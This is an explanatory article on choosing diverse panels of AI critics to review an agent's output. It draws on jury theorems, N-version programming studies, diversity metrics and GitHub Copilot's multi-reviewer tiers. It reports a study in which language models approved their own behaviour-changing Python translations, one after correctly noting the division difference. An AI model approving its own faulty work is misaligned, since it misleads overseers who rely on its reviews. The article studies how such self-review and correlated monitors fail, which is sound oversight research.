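# Choosing a diverse panel of critics for an AI agent's review of its own work

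## What is a panel of critics, and why would an agent use one?

A panel of critics is a group of AI reviewers that examine the same piece of work and report the errors they find. The work usually comes from an AI agent, a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps (reading files, writing code, running it, searching the web) with little human direction. Agents make mistakes and produce more than people can read line by line, so developers often have them check their own work before anyone relies on it. In the simplest arrangement, the model that wrote the work rereads it. A panel replaces that rereading with several reviews by other models, copies of the same model with different instructions, or reviewers given different evidence.

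A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first overlooks. Otherwise, it doubles the work of reviewing and finds nothing extra. A reviewer that differs from the others may still be too poor to be useful, so anyone choosing a panel has to consider both how good each reviewer is and whether the reviewers overlook different errors.

### The review loop

Suppose an agent has to move an old program from Python 2, a retired version of the language, to Python 3. The review runs as follows.

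1. The agent drafts. The model that produces the work, the author model, writes the Python 3 version.
2. Each critic reads the draft and reports findings. A critic is usually a model together with a prompt, a context (the text and files it receives) and a set of tools, so one model can fill several seats on the same panel. A finding is one specific error, for instance that a function used to return a whole number and now returns a decimal.
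3. A fixed rule or a further model merges the findings. It has to recognise when two critics have described the same error in different words, and it may throw out findings that look wrong.
4. The author model receives the merged list and revises. The new draft can go back to the critics until they report nothing serious or the agent reaches a limit on rounds.

Developers can vary the critics by giving them different personas, which are roles such as "security engineer" that the prompt tells the model to adopt. They can also draw critics from different model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a lineage of training. Finally, they can run a critic in a fresh context, a new session without the conversation that produced the draft, so that the author model's justifications do not influence the review.

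Some findings are false alarms, which report an error that is not there. In this loop a false alarm can waste time, and an author model that accepts the finding may also rewrite code that worked. Reviewer quality therefore depends on both how many real errors a critic finds and how few false alarms it raises. For the whole panel, the first measure becomes coverage, the share of the real errors that at least one critic finds. Computing coverage requires knowing what the real errors are, so researchers often work with planted errors, which they put into a piece of work on purpose.

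### Voting on a verdict and pooling findings

People ask a panel either whether a piece of work is right or what is wrong with it. The obvious way to get a single verdict on the first question is to have the critics vote. The second question needs a list of problems, and the obvious way to get one is to pool every critic's findings. Diversity helps with both, but in different ways.

If a draft contains nine errors and each of three critics finds a different three, pooling their findings gives a list of all nine. A vote that keeps only the errors reported by at least two critics would leave the list empty. If all three critics had found the same three errors, pooling and voting would each have returned those three. So critics that find entirely different errors make the best possible panel for pooling but the worst possible one for voting on each finding.

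A majority vote on verdicts works better when the critics agree on the right answers but make different mistakes. Suppose three critics each judge nine functions as correct or faulty, and each misjudges three. If each misjudges a different three, the other two critics outvote every mistake and the panel gets all nine right. If they all misjudge the same three, the panel does no better than any one critic. Pooling the critics' findings works best when some critic notices what the others missed, so even a critic that finds very little can be useful if its findings are new. But false alarms accumulate in the pool just as real findings do.

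Correlated errors undermine both uses. Errors are correlated when critics get the same items wrong more often than their individual error rates would predict if they erred independently. Eight critics with correlated errors may provide no more information than two or three independent ones, and that smaller number is the panel's effective number of votes.

### Why one critic is not enough

The simplest choice of critic is the model that wrote the work. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) measured how much that model can be trusted. Eleven models from seven families translated 60 Python 2 functions, each at most ten lines long, to Python 3 under three differently worded prompts, for 1,980 translations in all. Twenty of the functions contained traps, meaning code whose behaviour can change in translation without a crash or warning. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python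 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. A test program compared the output of each translation with the correct output of the original function, and counted a change of type (2 becoming 2.0) as a change of behaviour. Of the 660 translations of trap functions, 262 (39.7%) behaved differently from the original.

In a separate call, each model then compared the old function with its own translation and judged whether the two behaved the same. The models were not told whose translation they were judging. They approved 83 of the 262 faulty translations (31.7%).

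Few of the models were close to that average. Six of the 11 approved none of their own errors (the paper's text gives five, but its per-model figures show six). The other five approved 20.6%, 26.1%, 77.1%, 81.8% and 100%. These rates imply that three models account for 70 of the 83 approvals. Models that translated better were not reliably better at reviewing their own work. The model that broke the most trap functions, 65% of its attempts, approved none of the broken translations, while the model that approved all of its errors had broken 41.7%. In one review, this second model correctly stated that the division operator works differently in the two versions of Python and noted that the translation kept the operator, but still concluded that "the behavior remains the same".

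The six models' record of approving no faulty translations is hard to interpret because Reddy and colleagues don't report how often models rejected sound ones. A critic that always answered "no" would have the same record. The models tested were also old or small, ranging from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the strongest down to Llama 3.1 8B, so 31.7% is a poor estimate for the agents of late 2026. The split between models that catch their own errors and models that approve them seems more likely to last. Without a test against known answers, a developer could not have told which kind a given author model was, and a second critic gives some protection if the author model approves its own errors.

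It is less clear how much insurance this provides, since the experiment had no model review another's work. Discouragingly, the models tended to break the same functions. The correlation between two models' failure rates across the functions averaged 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Under every prompt, at least eight of the 11 models failed on each of a small core of number-handling functions. These were errors in writing, not reviewing, but a critic that would have made the same mistake itself is probably less likely to notice it.

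### From self-critique to panels

The loop is older than today's agents. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised its own answers against a written list of principles and then revised the answers, which became training data. Self-Refine, from Madaan and colleagues in 2023, needed no training. A model wrote an answer, then repeatedly gave feedback on it and revised it at the time of use. In both methods, the same model wrote and criticised the answers.

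In *N-CRITICS*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested the use of outside critics on factual questions. Meta's Llama-70b answered 400 questions from each of three collections, collected criticism from itself and from WizardLM-70b, and revised its answers up to three times. Exactly correct answers rose from 73.2% to 78.0% on one collection and by about one to two percentage points on the others. Smaller models did not help as critics on this task and sometimes made the answers worse. In a second test, on removing toxic language, adding critics helped up to the fourth, after which the improvement levelled off. The panel for factual questions was hardly diverse by later standards, because WizardLM is a variant of Llama.

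*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues at the company Cohere, 2024) introduced the "panel of LLM evaluators" (an LLM is a large language model). Three smaller models from three families scored finished answers but did not suggest fixes, and a vote or an average combined their scores into one verdict. The panel matched human judgements better than a single large model did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

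### A panel in everyday use

By late 2026 panels were part of ordinary programming tools. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has an AI assistant, Copilot, that reviews pull requests, the changes that a programmer or an agent proposes to a shared program. In September GitHub announced an "ensemble of agents" for its cheapest level of review, Lite (*Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review*, 2026). In November it gave the middle level, Balanced, three reviewers and another model to combine their findings (*Copilot code review*, 2026). It added a third level, Max, on November 30 in a post titled "More agents, fewer blind spots" (listed in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*). Pogorelec's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that Max puts eight reviewers from three models on each change, and gives GitHub's figures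 for all three levels.

| Level | Reviewers | How Copilot combines findings | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Additional AI reviewer | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8 | Additional AI reviewer | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more. The comparison is loose because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including external ones, but tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three.

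A panel can have several reviewers that all run the same model. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, a report for a Korean news site, describes the two cheaper levels of GitHub Copilot's review: Lite runs four copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and Balanced runs three copies of GPT-6.1 Sol and uses GPT-6 Astra to combine the results. Copies can help because a model does not find the same bugs on every run. GitHub reasons that a reviewer with a 60% chance of catching a given bug would catch it 84% of the time in two runs if the runs were independent. They are not fully independent, and the gains shrink after the third run because each model, as a result of its training, rarely catches certain bugs no matter how many times it runs.

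For that reason GitHub also tried mixing models. It tested them on ReviewBench, a set of representative pull requests with known problems from several sources (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). At a budget of $3 per review, the best arrangement with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best combining GPT-6.1 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. 송 notes that the gap could not have been negative, because a search over mixed panels includes the single-model ones. The benchmark has only 219 changes, so a wider search will also find a few combinations that score well by chance. Still, a gain of 4.9 points at equal cost is decent evidence that the two models miss somewhat different bugs.

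In one of GitHub's examples, three reviewers examined a change to a program that keeps temporary copies of product data. All three reported that the code gave an expiry time in seconds where the program expected milliseconds. Two reported that a renamed product would keep its old name in the stored copy. One reported that the program would crash if a product was missing. The first two findings were real bugs, but the third was a false alarm because a file outside the change already handled missing products.

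If Copilot publishes every finding, the review includes both bugs and the false alarm. If it requires two votes, the review includes only the two bugs, and if it requires three, it loses one of them. The two-vote rule works here only because the lone finding happened to be wrong. If that finding had been right, the rule would still have deleted it, even though a diverse panel is supposed to catch errors that only one critic can see. An additional reviewer could open the other file and check the lone finding, but this takes more time and money than counting votes.

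Designing a panel means deciding which critics to include and how many, and finding a way to tell whether they cover different assumptions. GitHub can measure how well different combinations perform because it has a benchmark with known bugs, and it picks the best combination for each price. An agent writing a research plan or a legal memo has no such list of errors to test candidates on. It can count the critics and check that their names and instructions differ, but that doesn't show whether they cover different assumptions. If all of them approve the work, it may be sound, or they may all have made the same false assumption, such as that division works the same way in two versions of Python.

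## When do several critics catch more than one?

Mathematicians and engineers worked out when several judges beat one long before language models existed, first for juries and later for software.

### Majority votes

In 1785 Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The simple version in *Jury theorems* uses two axioms. Independence means that the chance of one voter being right doesn't depend on whether another is right. Competence means that each voter is right more than half the time. Under these axioms a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

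If three critics are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 43.2%. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, rising to 68.3% with five critics and about 98% with 101. The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single critic when each critic is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

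Critics' errors are rarely independent, because some items are harder than others for all of them. Suppose each critic is right on 90% of an easy half of the items and 30% of a hard half, so its average is still 60%, and the critics err independently within each half. The majority of three is then right on 97.2% of the easy items but only 21.6% of the hard ones, or 59.4% overall, slightly worse than one critic alone. Adding more critics lowers accuracy further, because a larger majority is more likely to choose the answer that each critic is more likely to give, and on the hard half that answer is wrong.

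In this example, the correlation between two critics' votes is 0.375. Another panel can have the same correlation for a different reason. Suppose that on 37.5% of items every critic copies its answer from one shared source, which is right 60% of the time, and that on the other items the critics judge independently. This panel does improve as it grows.

| Critics voting | Independent | Shared source on 37.5% of items | Shared hard half |
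|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 65.2% | 57.7% |
| Very many | 100% | 85% | 50% |

The last two columns have the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between any two critics, yet one rises to 85% and the other falls to 50%. The correlation coefficient alone therefore doesn't show whether more votes will help. That also depends on whether the critics are usually wrong on the items where they agree.

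Krishna Ladha's 1992 work on correlated votes dealt with voters who depend on a few dominant "schools of thought". Suppose nine voters, each right 60% of the time, belong to three schools whose members always vote alike. Their majority is right 64.8% of the time, the same as for three independent voters, while nine independent voters would reach 73.3%. According to *A Model of Jury Decisions*, a growing jury in models of this kind still approaches certainty, as Condorcet concluded, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, for juries of equally able members, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy and negative correlation raises it. Enlarging a positively correlated jury can reduce its accuracy until it reaches a certain size and increase it after that.

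Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved, under premises they consider defensible, that large groups are fallible but better than small ones. Those premises must exclude cases like the shared hard half, where the larger group does worse. A developer who adds votes to a panel is in effect assuming that its critics are seldom misled together.

### Pooled findings

In this example, the same critics look for errors and pool their findings instead of voting. Each critic finds 90% of the easy half of the errors and 30% of the hard half, or 60% overall.

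The same errors are hard for both critics. Both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the easy errors and 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the hard ones. The average is 25%, so their combined coverage is 75%. If they missed errors independently, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and their coverage would be 84%.

If we replace the second critic with one that also finds 60% of errors but finds easy the ones the first finds hard, coverage rises to 93%. In each half of the errors, one critic misses 10% and the other misses 70%, so both miss only 7%. Three critics of the original kind cover 82.8%, five cover 91.6%, and it takes six to exceed 93%.

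Software engineers worked out this arithmetic in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a vote picks the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978 and notes that cost limited its use until language models made extra versions cheap.

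In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled versions that programmers write independently by the same method. Let m be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so m varies. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of m², which can be split into two parts:

chance that both fail = (average of m)² + variance of m

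For the two similar critics, m is 0.1 on half the items and 0.7 on the other half. Its average is 0.4 and its variance is 0.09, so the chance that both miss an error is 0.4² + 0.09 = 0.25. Whenever difficulty varies, the variance is positive, so programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their writers never spoke to each other.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions written by different methods. They replaced the variance with the covariance between the two methods' failure rates, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For the complementary critics it is −0.09, so both miss 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, or 7%, of errors. In this model, two critics can do better than independence, but only if different things are hard for each. Keeping the critics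 from communicating achieves at most the result that Eckhardt and Lee described.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, for the part of a hypothetical anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a reference program.

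The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. The paper's test statistic implies that if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million cases. This happened 1,255 times, and on two occasions eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed together, including one from Virginia and one from Irvine that did so on 325 cases.

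About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. That mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same case only eight times. Critics with the same misconception may therefore still miss different errors, depending on the rest of their reasoning.

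Knight and Leveson considered several explanations. Some parts of any problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove the faults found in only one program and leave the shared ones behind. If this second explanation is right, an agent that tests its code before asking for a review is left mostly with errors that many critics would miss.

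The experiment used one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Their original paper concluded only that N-version systems might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, and that more versions might make up the difference. In their own data, a vote among all 27 programs would have been right on every case because no more than eight ever failed together, but on a panel of three critics, two that fail together are already a majority.

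### False alarms

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If three critics each wrongly flag 10% of sound items, independently of one another, the chance that none of them flags a given sound item is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. At least one critic therefore wrongly flags about 27.1% of sound items.

In a hypothetical draft of 100 functions, ten are faulty. Each critic finds 60% of the faults and independently raises false alarms at a 10% rate.

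| Panel | Faults found if misses are independent | Faults found if critics share a hard half | False alarms among 90 sound functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Three critics, pooled | 9.4 | 8.3 | 24.4 |
| Three critics, at least two must agree | 6.5 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

Pooling the critics' reports finds the most faults, but they are hard to pick out among the false alarms. Voting removes most of the false alarms but finds only about as many faults as one critic. Pooling would work best with critics that miss different faults but raise the same false alarms, because the pool would then list each false alarm only once. Shared false alarms are the worst kind for voting, because they survive the vote.

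By these numbers, another critic finds more faults but also raises more false alarms. When the critics all find the same half of the faults hard, adding a third to a pooled pair finds 0.8 more faults and raises 7.3 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each extra fault. Adding a complementary second critic to the first finds 3.3 more faults and raises 8.1 more false alarms, or about two and a half for each extra fault. The agent has to investigate each false alarm, so a larger panel can find more faults and still be less useful.

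### Averaged scores

Some panels give scores, such as an estimate of how long a plan will take, and average them. For averages there is an exact equation linking diversity and error. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numerical estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

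The spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 10 and three critics estimate 8, 11 and 14. Their average is 11, so its squared error is 1. The critics' squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The estimates' squared distances from 11 are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The equation gives 1 = 7 − 6.

It works because each estimate's distance from the truth is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum gives a cross term for each estimate, and the cross terms add up to zero because deviations from an average do.

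Increasing the spread reduces the group's error only when the spread grows by more than the members' average squared error. If the estimates were 5, 11 and 17, the spread would be 24 instead of 6, but the members' average squared error would be 25 instead of 7, so the group's error would still be 1. Krogh and Vedelsby met this trade-off when they tried to make five networks differ by withholding different training examples from each. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples left the group's error about the same as withholding none. In other set-ups, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They also noted that the best weight for a member can be zero if it is very inaccurate or adds too little to what the others provide.

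Spread is useful in practice, since you can calculate it without knowing the true answer. Because the group's squared error can't be negative, the spread can't exceed the members' average squared error, so wide disagreement proves that some members are far off. But critics can also agree and be wrong. Three critics that all estimate 14 have a spread of zero and a squared error of 16. An agent can still reasonably use disagreement to decide where to look harder.

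The equation applies to averages under squared error, not to majority votes or lists of findings. Whether diversity matters more than ability also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical and mathematical problems. Reviewing code or a proof seems more like solving a technical or mathematical problem than estimating a quantity.

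### Can diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a random team from a varied pool of problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to resemble each other. They supported the claim with a computer simulation and a theorem.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with a small example. Four candidate solutions are worth 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum. Each solver starts from one of them and either moves to a better one or stays put.

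| Starting solution | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (25%) | b | a | b |
| b (50%) | b | c | b |
| c (75%) | d | c | c |
| d (100%) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 75% | 68.75% | 68.75% |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but from a it reaches only b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d. Taking turns, the two always reach d, whereas any number of copies of solver 1 still average 75%. Solvers 2 and 3 together also outperform solver 1 on average value, the measure by which the theorem ranks solvers. They reach c from every start except d and average 81.25%. Romaniega argues that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it here, which is true of reaching d from c but not of average value.

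The theorem needs these assumptions, one of which Hong and Page left out:

- All solvers agree on how good each solution is, and no two solutions are equally good. The original paper omitted the second half of this condition.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Copies of a solver achieve no more than one copy does.
- Every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution.
- Whenever a solution is not the best, some solver in the pool can improve it.
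- One solver has a higher average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best individuals if both come from an unlimited supply of copies.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it and argued that the corrected version is trivial. She illustrated this with six solvers and a die. If you roll the die 50 times and take the solver that matches each roll, you will almost certainly have at least one copy of all six. If you roll it 10,000 times and pick the 50 best, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of the single best solver. The assumptions guarantee that all six solvers together never fail, so the first group unsurprisingly beats 50 copies of one solver that sometimes fails.

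Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness, a familiar tool in algorithm design, rather than of diversity. In Thompson's replication, the most diverse groups possible did worse than a typical random group.

Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but found considerable value in the discussion of randomness. Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that diversity does explain the result and that the dispute shows that clearer measures of diversity are needed.

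Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. Solvers search a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random value, for the highest one. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moves ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher point. When it gets stuck, the next solver takes over. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average of 94.82 out of 100, compared with 92.53 for the nine best individual solvers, and did better in 97.6% of runs.

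Grim and colleagues also tested a group whose members repeated as few step lengths as possible. This group beat the random one, the opposite of what Thompson had found. The results differ because the two studies measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which counts the positions in which two solvers' lists differ. By that measure, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ as much as possible, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues looked at which steps the group's lists contained in total. Two critics who used the same checklist in different orders would look diverse by the first measure but redundant by the second, which is the sensible measure for a panel that pools its findings.

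However, the advantage of random groups depended on the problem. With completely random values, a solver's score on one landscape barely predicted its score on another (a correlation of 0.16), so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues then made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had related values. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89, and with somewhat more smoothing, groups of the best solvers narrowly outperformed random groups. With a wider choice of step lengths, the random groups did better again. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski concluded from their own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

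Thompson was right that the theorem has little relevance to hiring, and it has little more to AI critics, because its assumptions don't hold for them. Critics can make work worse, since an author model can break sound code in response to a false alarm. They don't all recognise a correct finding. Copies of one model can add something, as GitHub's repeated reviews showed. The theorem also cannot apply to a panel that only votes "right" or "wrong". With two options, a solver can fail only by staying with the wrong one. The theorem assumes that every solver does this, but also that at least one solver switches to the right one.

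The reason groups of top performers can disappoint does carry over to critics. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* attributes it to "expert homogeneity", meaning that the best individual strategies resemble each other on all but the most irregular problems. Choosing critics by their individual scores can therefore fill a panel with near-duplicates. But dropping the strong ones would be a mistake. When Grim and colleagues had all nine solvers in a group search at once and continue from the best point any of them found, groups with three or four top performers did best, ahead of both all-expert and all-random groups.

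Mayo-Wilson reads Hong and Page as showing only that "pick the best individuals" is not a conceptual truth. A simple calculation shows this for critics. Suppose easy and hard errors are equally common, critics miss errors independently, and the panel already has a critic that finds 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. Adding a second critic with the same profile brings coverage, the share of all errors that at least one critic finds, to 75%. A weaker candidate that finds 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones averages only 40%, but adding it instead brings coverage to 85%. If the two candidates raise equally many false alarms, the weaker one is the better choice, though ranking critics by their individual scores would not have picked it.

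## How can the diversity of a panel be measured?

A developer choosing critics needs a measure of how much any two of them overlap. Statisticians have proposed many such measures, which often rank the same pairs of critics differently. Most require an answer key, such as a list of planted errors.

Suppose critics A and B review a draft that contains 100 planted errors.

| | B finds it | B misses it | Total |
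|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A misses it | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Together the two critics find 80 of the 100 errors. If they missed errors independently, we would expect 42 errors to be found by both (0.7 × 0.6 × 100) and 12 to be missed by both (0.3 × 0.4 × 100). They actually both find 50 and both miss 20, so their misses are positively correlated.

### Comparing two critics

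For a pair of critics, let a be the number of errors both find (50 for A and B), b the number only the first finds (20), c the number only the second finds (10), d the number neither finds (20), and N the total number of errors. The table below compares A and B with two other pairs. Critic C finds 40 errors, all of which A also finds, so C adds nothing to A. Critics D and E have A and B's counts with a and d swapped, so they find 20 errors in common and both miss 50.

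| Measure | Formula | A and B | A and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (a + b + c) / N | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement | (b + c) / N | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Double fault | d / N | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Error consistency | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
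| Jaccard overlap of findings | a / (a + b + c) | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.400 |

A high disagreement means more diversity. For the five measures below it, a low value does.

Disagreement is the share of errors that exactly one critic finds. It counts any difference between critics, even when one is better than the other, so it gives all three pairs the same score.

The Jaccard overlap divides the shared findings by all the distinct findings. Here it ranks the pairs in exactly the wrong order for pooling, because weak critics have short lists and short lists overlap less. A developer can calculate it without an answer key, because the formula leaves out d, the errors nobody found. Some researchers apply the same formula to shared misses, which gives 20/50, or 0.40, for A and B, so readers need to check which version a reported "Jaccard similarity" uses.

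Double fault is the share of errors that both critics miss. If two critics pool their findings, their coverage is one minus the double fault, so double fault is the most useful number in the table for judging such a pair. But a high double fault can come from weak critics as well as similar ones. Two independent critics that each find half of the errors have a double fault of 0.25, which is worse than A and B's because the independent critics are weaker.

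Yule's Q and the phi coefficient both measure whether critics find the same errors more often than independence predicts. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence. Q correctly flags C as redundant, but it is −1 or 1 whenever one cell of the table is empty. If two critics both find 98 errors and each finds a different one of the other two, Q is −1, the most diverse value, even though the critics are nearly identical. Phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated with 1 for a find and 0 for a miss, is −0.01 for the same pair. However, phi can reach 1 only if both critics find the same number of errors. For critics that find 70 and 60, the highest possible value is 0.80, so A and B's 0.36 is a stronger association than it looks.

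Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues devised in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, measures how much more often two critics agree than they would by chance, where agreeing means being both right or both wrong. A and B agree on 70 of the 100 errors. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, so they exceed chance by 16 points out of a possible 46, which gives an error consistency of 0.35. The correction for chance matters because good critics agree often even if they are independent. Two independent critics that each find 90% of the errors would agree on 82% of them, while two that each find half would agree on 50%. When both critics find the same number of errors, error consistency equals phi.

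Phi, Q, disagreement and error consistency all count an error that both critics find the same way as one that both miss. So they don't distinguish the pair A and B, which together find 80 errors, from the pair D and E, which together find 50.

The measures are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, sets out an identity that links two of them to accuracy:

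1 − average accuracy = double fault + ½ × disagreement

For A and B, this is 0.35 = 0.20 + 0.15. Once the critics' average accuracy is known, disagreement can be calculated from double fault, and vice versa.

None of these numbers covers false alarms. Two critics may overlap heavily on real errors but hardly at all on false alarms, so a developer needs a second table for sound items. Planting errors doesn't settle which findings are false alarms, because the draft may also contain real errors that nobody planted. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in an earlier answer key. For its new tests, it accepted a task only if two separately written checkers found exactly the planted violations. This guarantees a complete key only for the rules that the checkers cover.

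A single coefficient also doesn't show which kinds of error a critic misses. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) broke results down by type of security flaw, using the findings of Snyk's own code scanner as the answer key. One configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the scanner's SQL-injection flaws, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, but none of its insecure-transport flaws, where data travels unprotected. The answer key favours the scanner, which scores 100% by definition. Still, a developer can use this kind of breakdown, unlike a phi of 0.36, to decide what to look for in the next critic.

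### When there are several ways to be wrong

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to fix two faults in error consistency. Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two models that give different wrong answers as agreeing. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives an option 51% and one that gives it 49% may count as opposites, while one at 51% and one at 99% count as the same.

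CAPA keeps the form of error consistency and changes what goes into it:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

observed agreement = average over items of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over items of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options for an item. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The terms p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The first part of the chance agreement is the probability that both models are right, and the second is the probability that both choose the same wrong option.

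Suppose A and B must classify each planted error as one of four kinds of fault, and their pattern of right and wrong answers is the same as before. They state only their top choice, so each probability is 1 or 0. The chance agreement is 0.42 + 0.12/3, or 0.46. If they give the same wrong answer on all 20 errors that both get wrong, the observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.44. If they give the same wrong answer on only five of them, the observed agreement is 0.55 and CAPA is 0.17. Error consistency is 0.35 in both cases. The difference matters for voting, because wrong answers that differ from each other can't form a majority.

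CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are only two options and critics state only their top choice. It needs a fixed set of options, which a free-text list of findings doesn't have. It also assumes that wrong answers given by chance are spread evenly across the wrong options, so if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, even critics with nothing else in common will look similar.

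### Effective votes

A panel of nine critics has 36 pairs, so developers usually want one number for the whole panel. The simplest is the average of a pairwise measure over all pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the average phi into an effective number of votes with a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

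where k is the number of critics and φ the average correlation between their errors.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n critics err independently and each critic's errors have variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²/n. For k correlated critics it is (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

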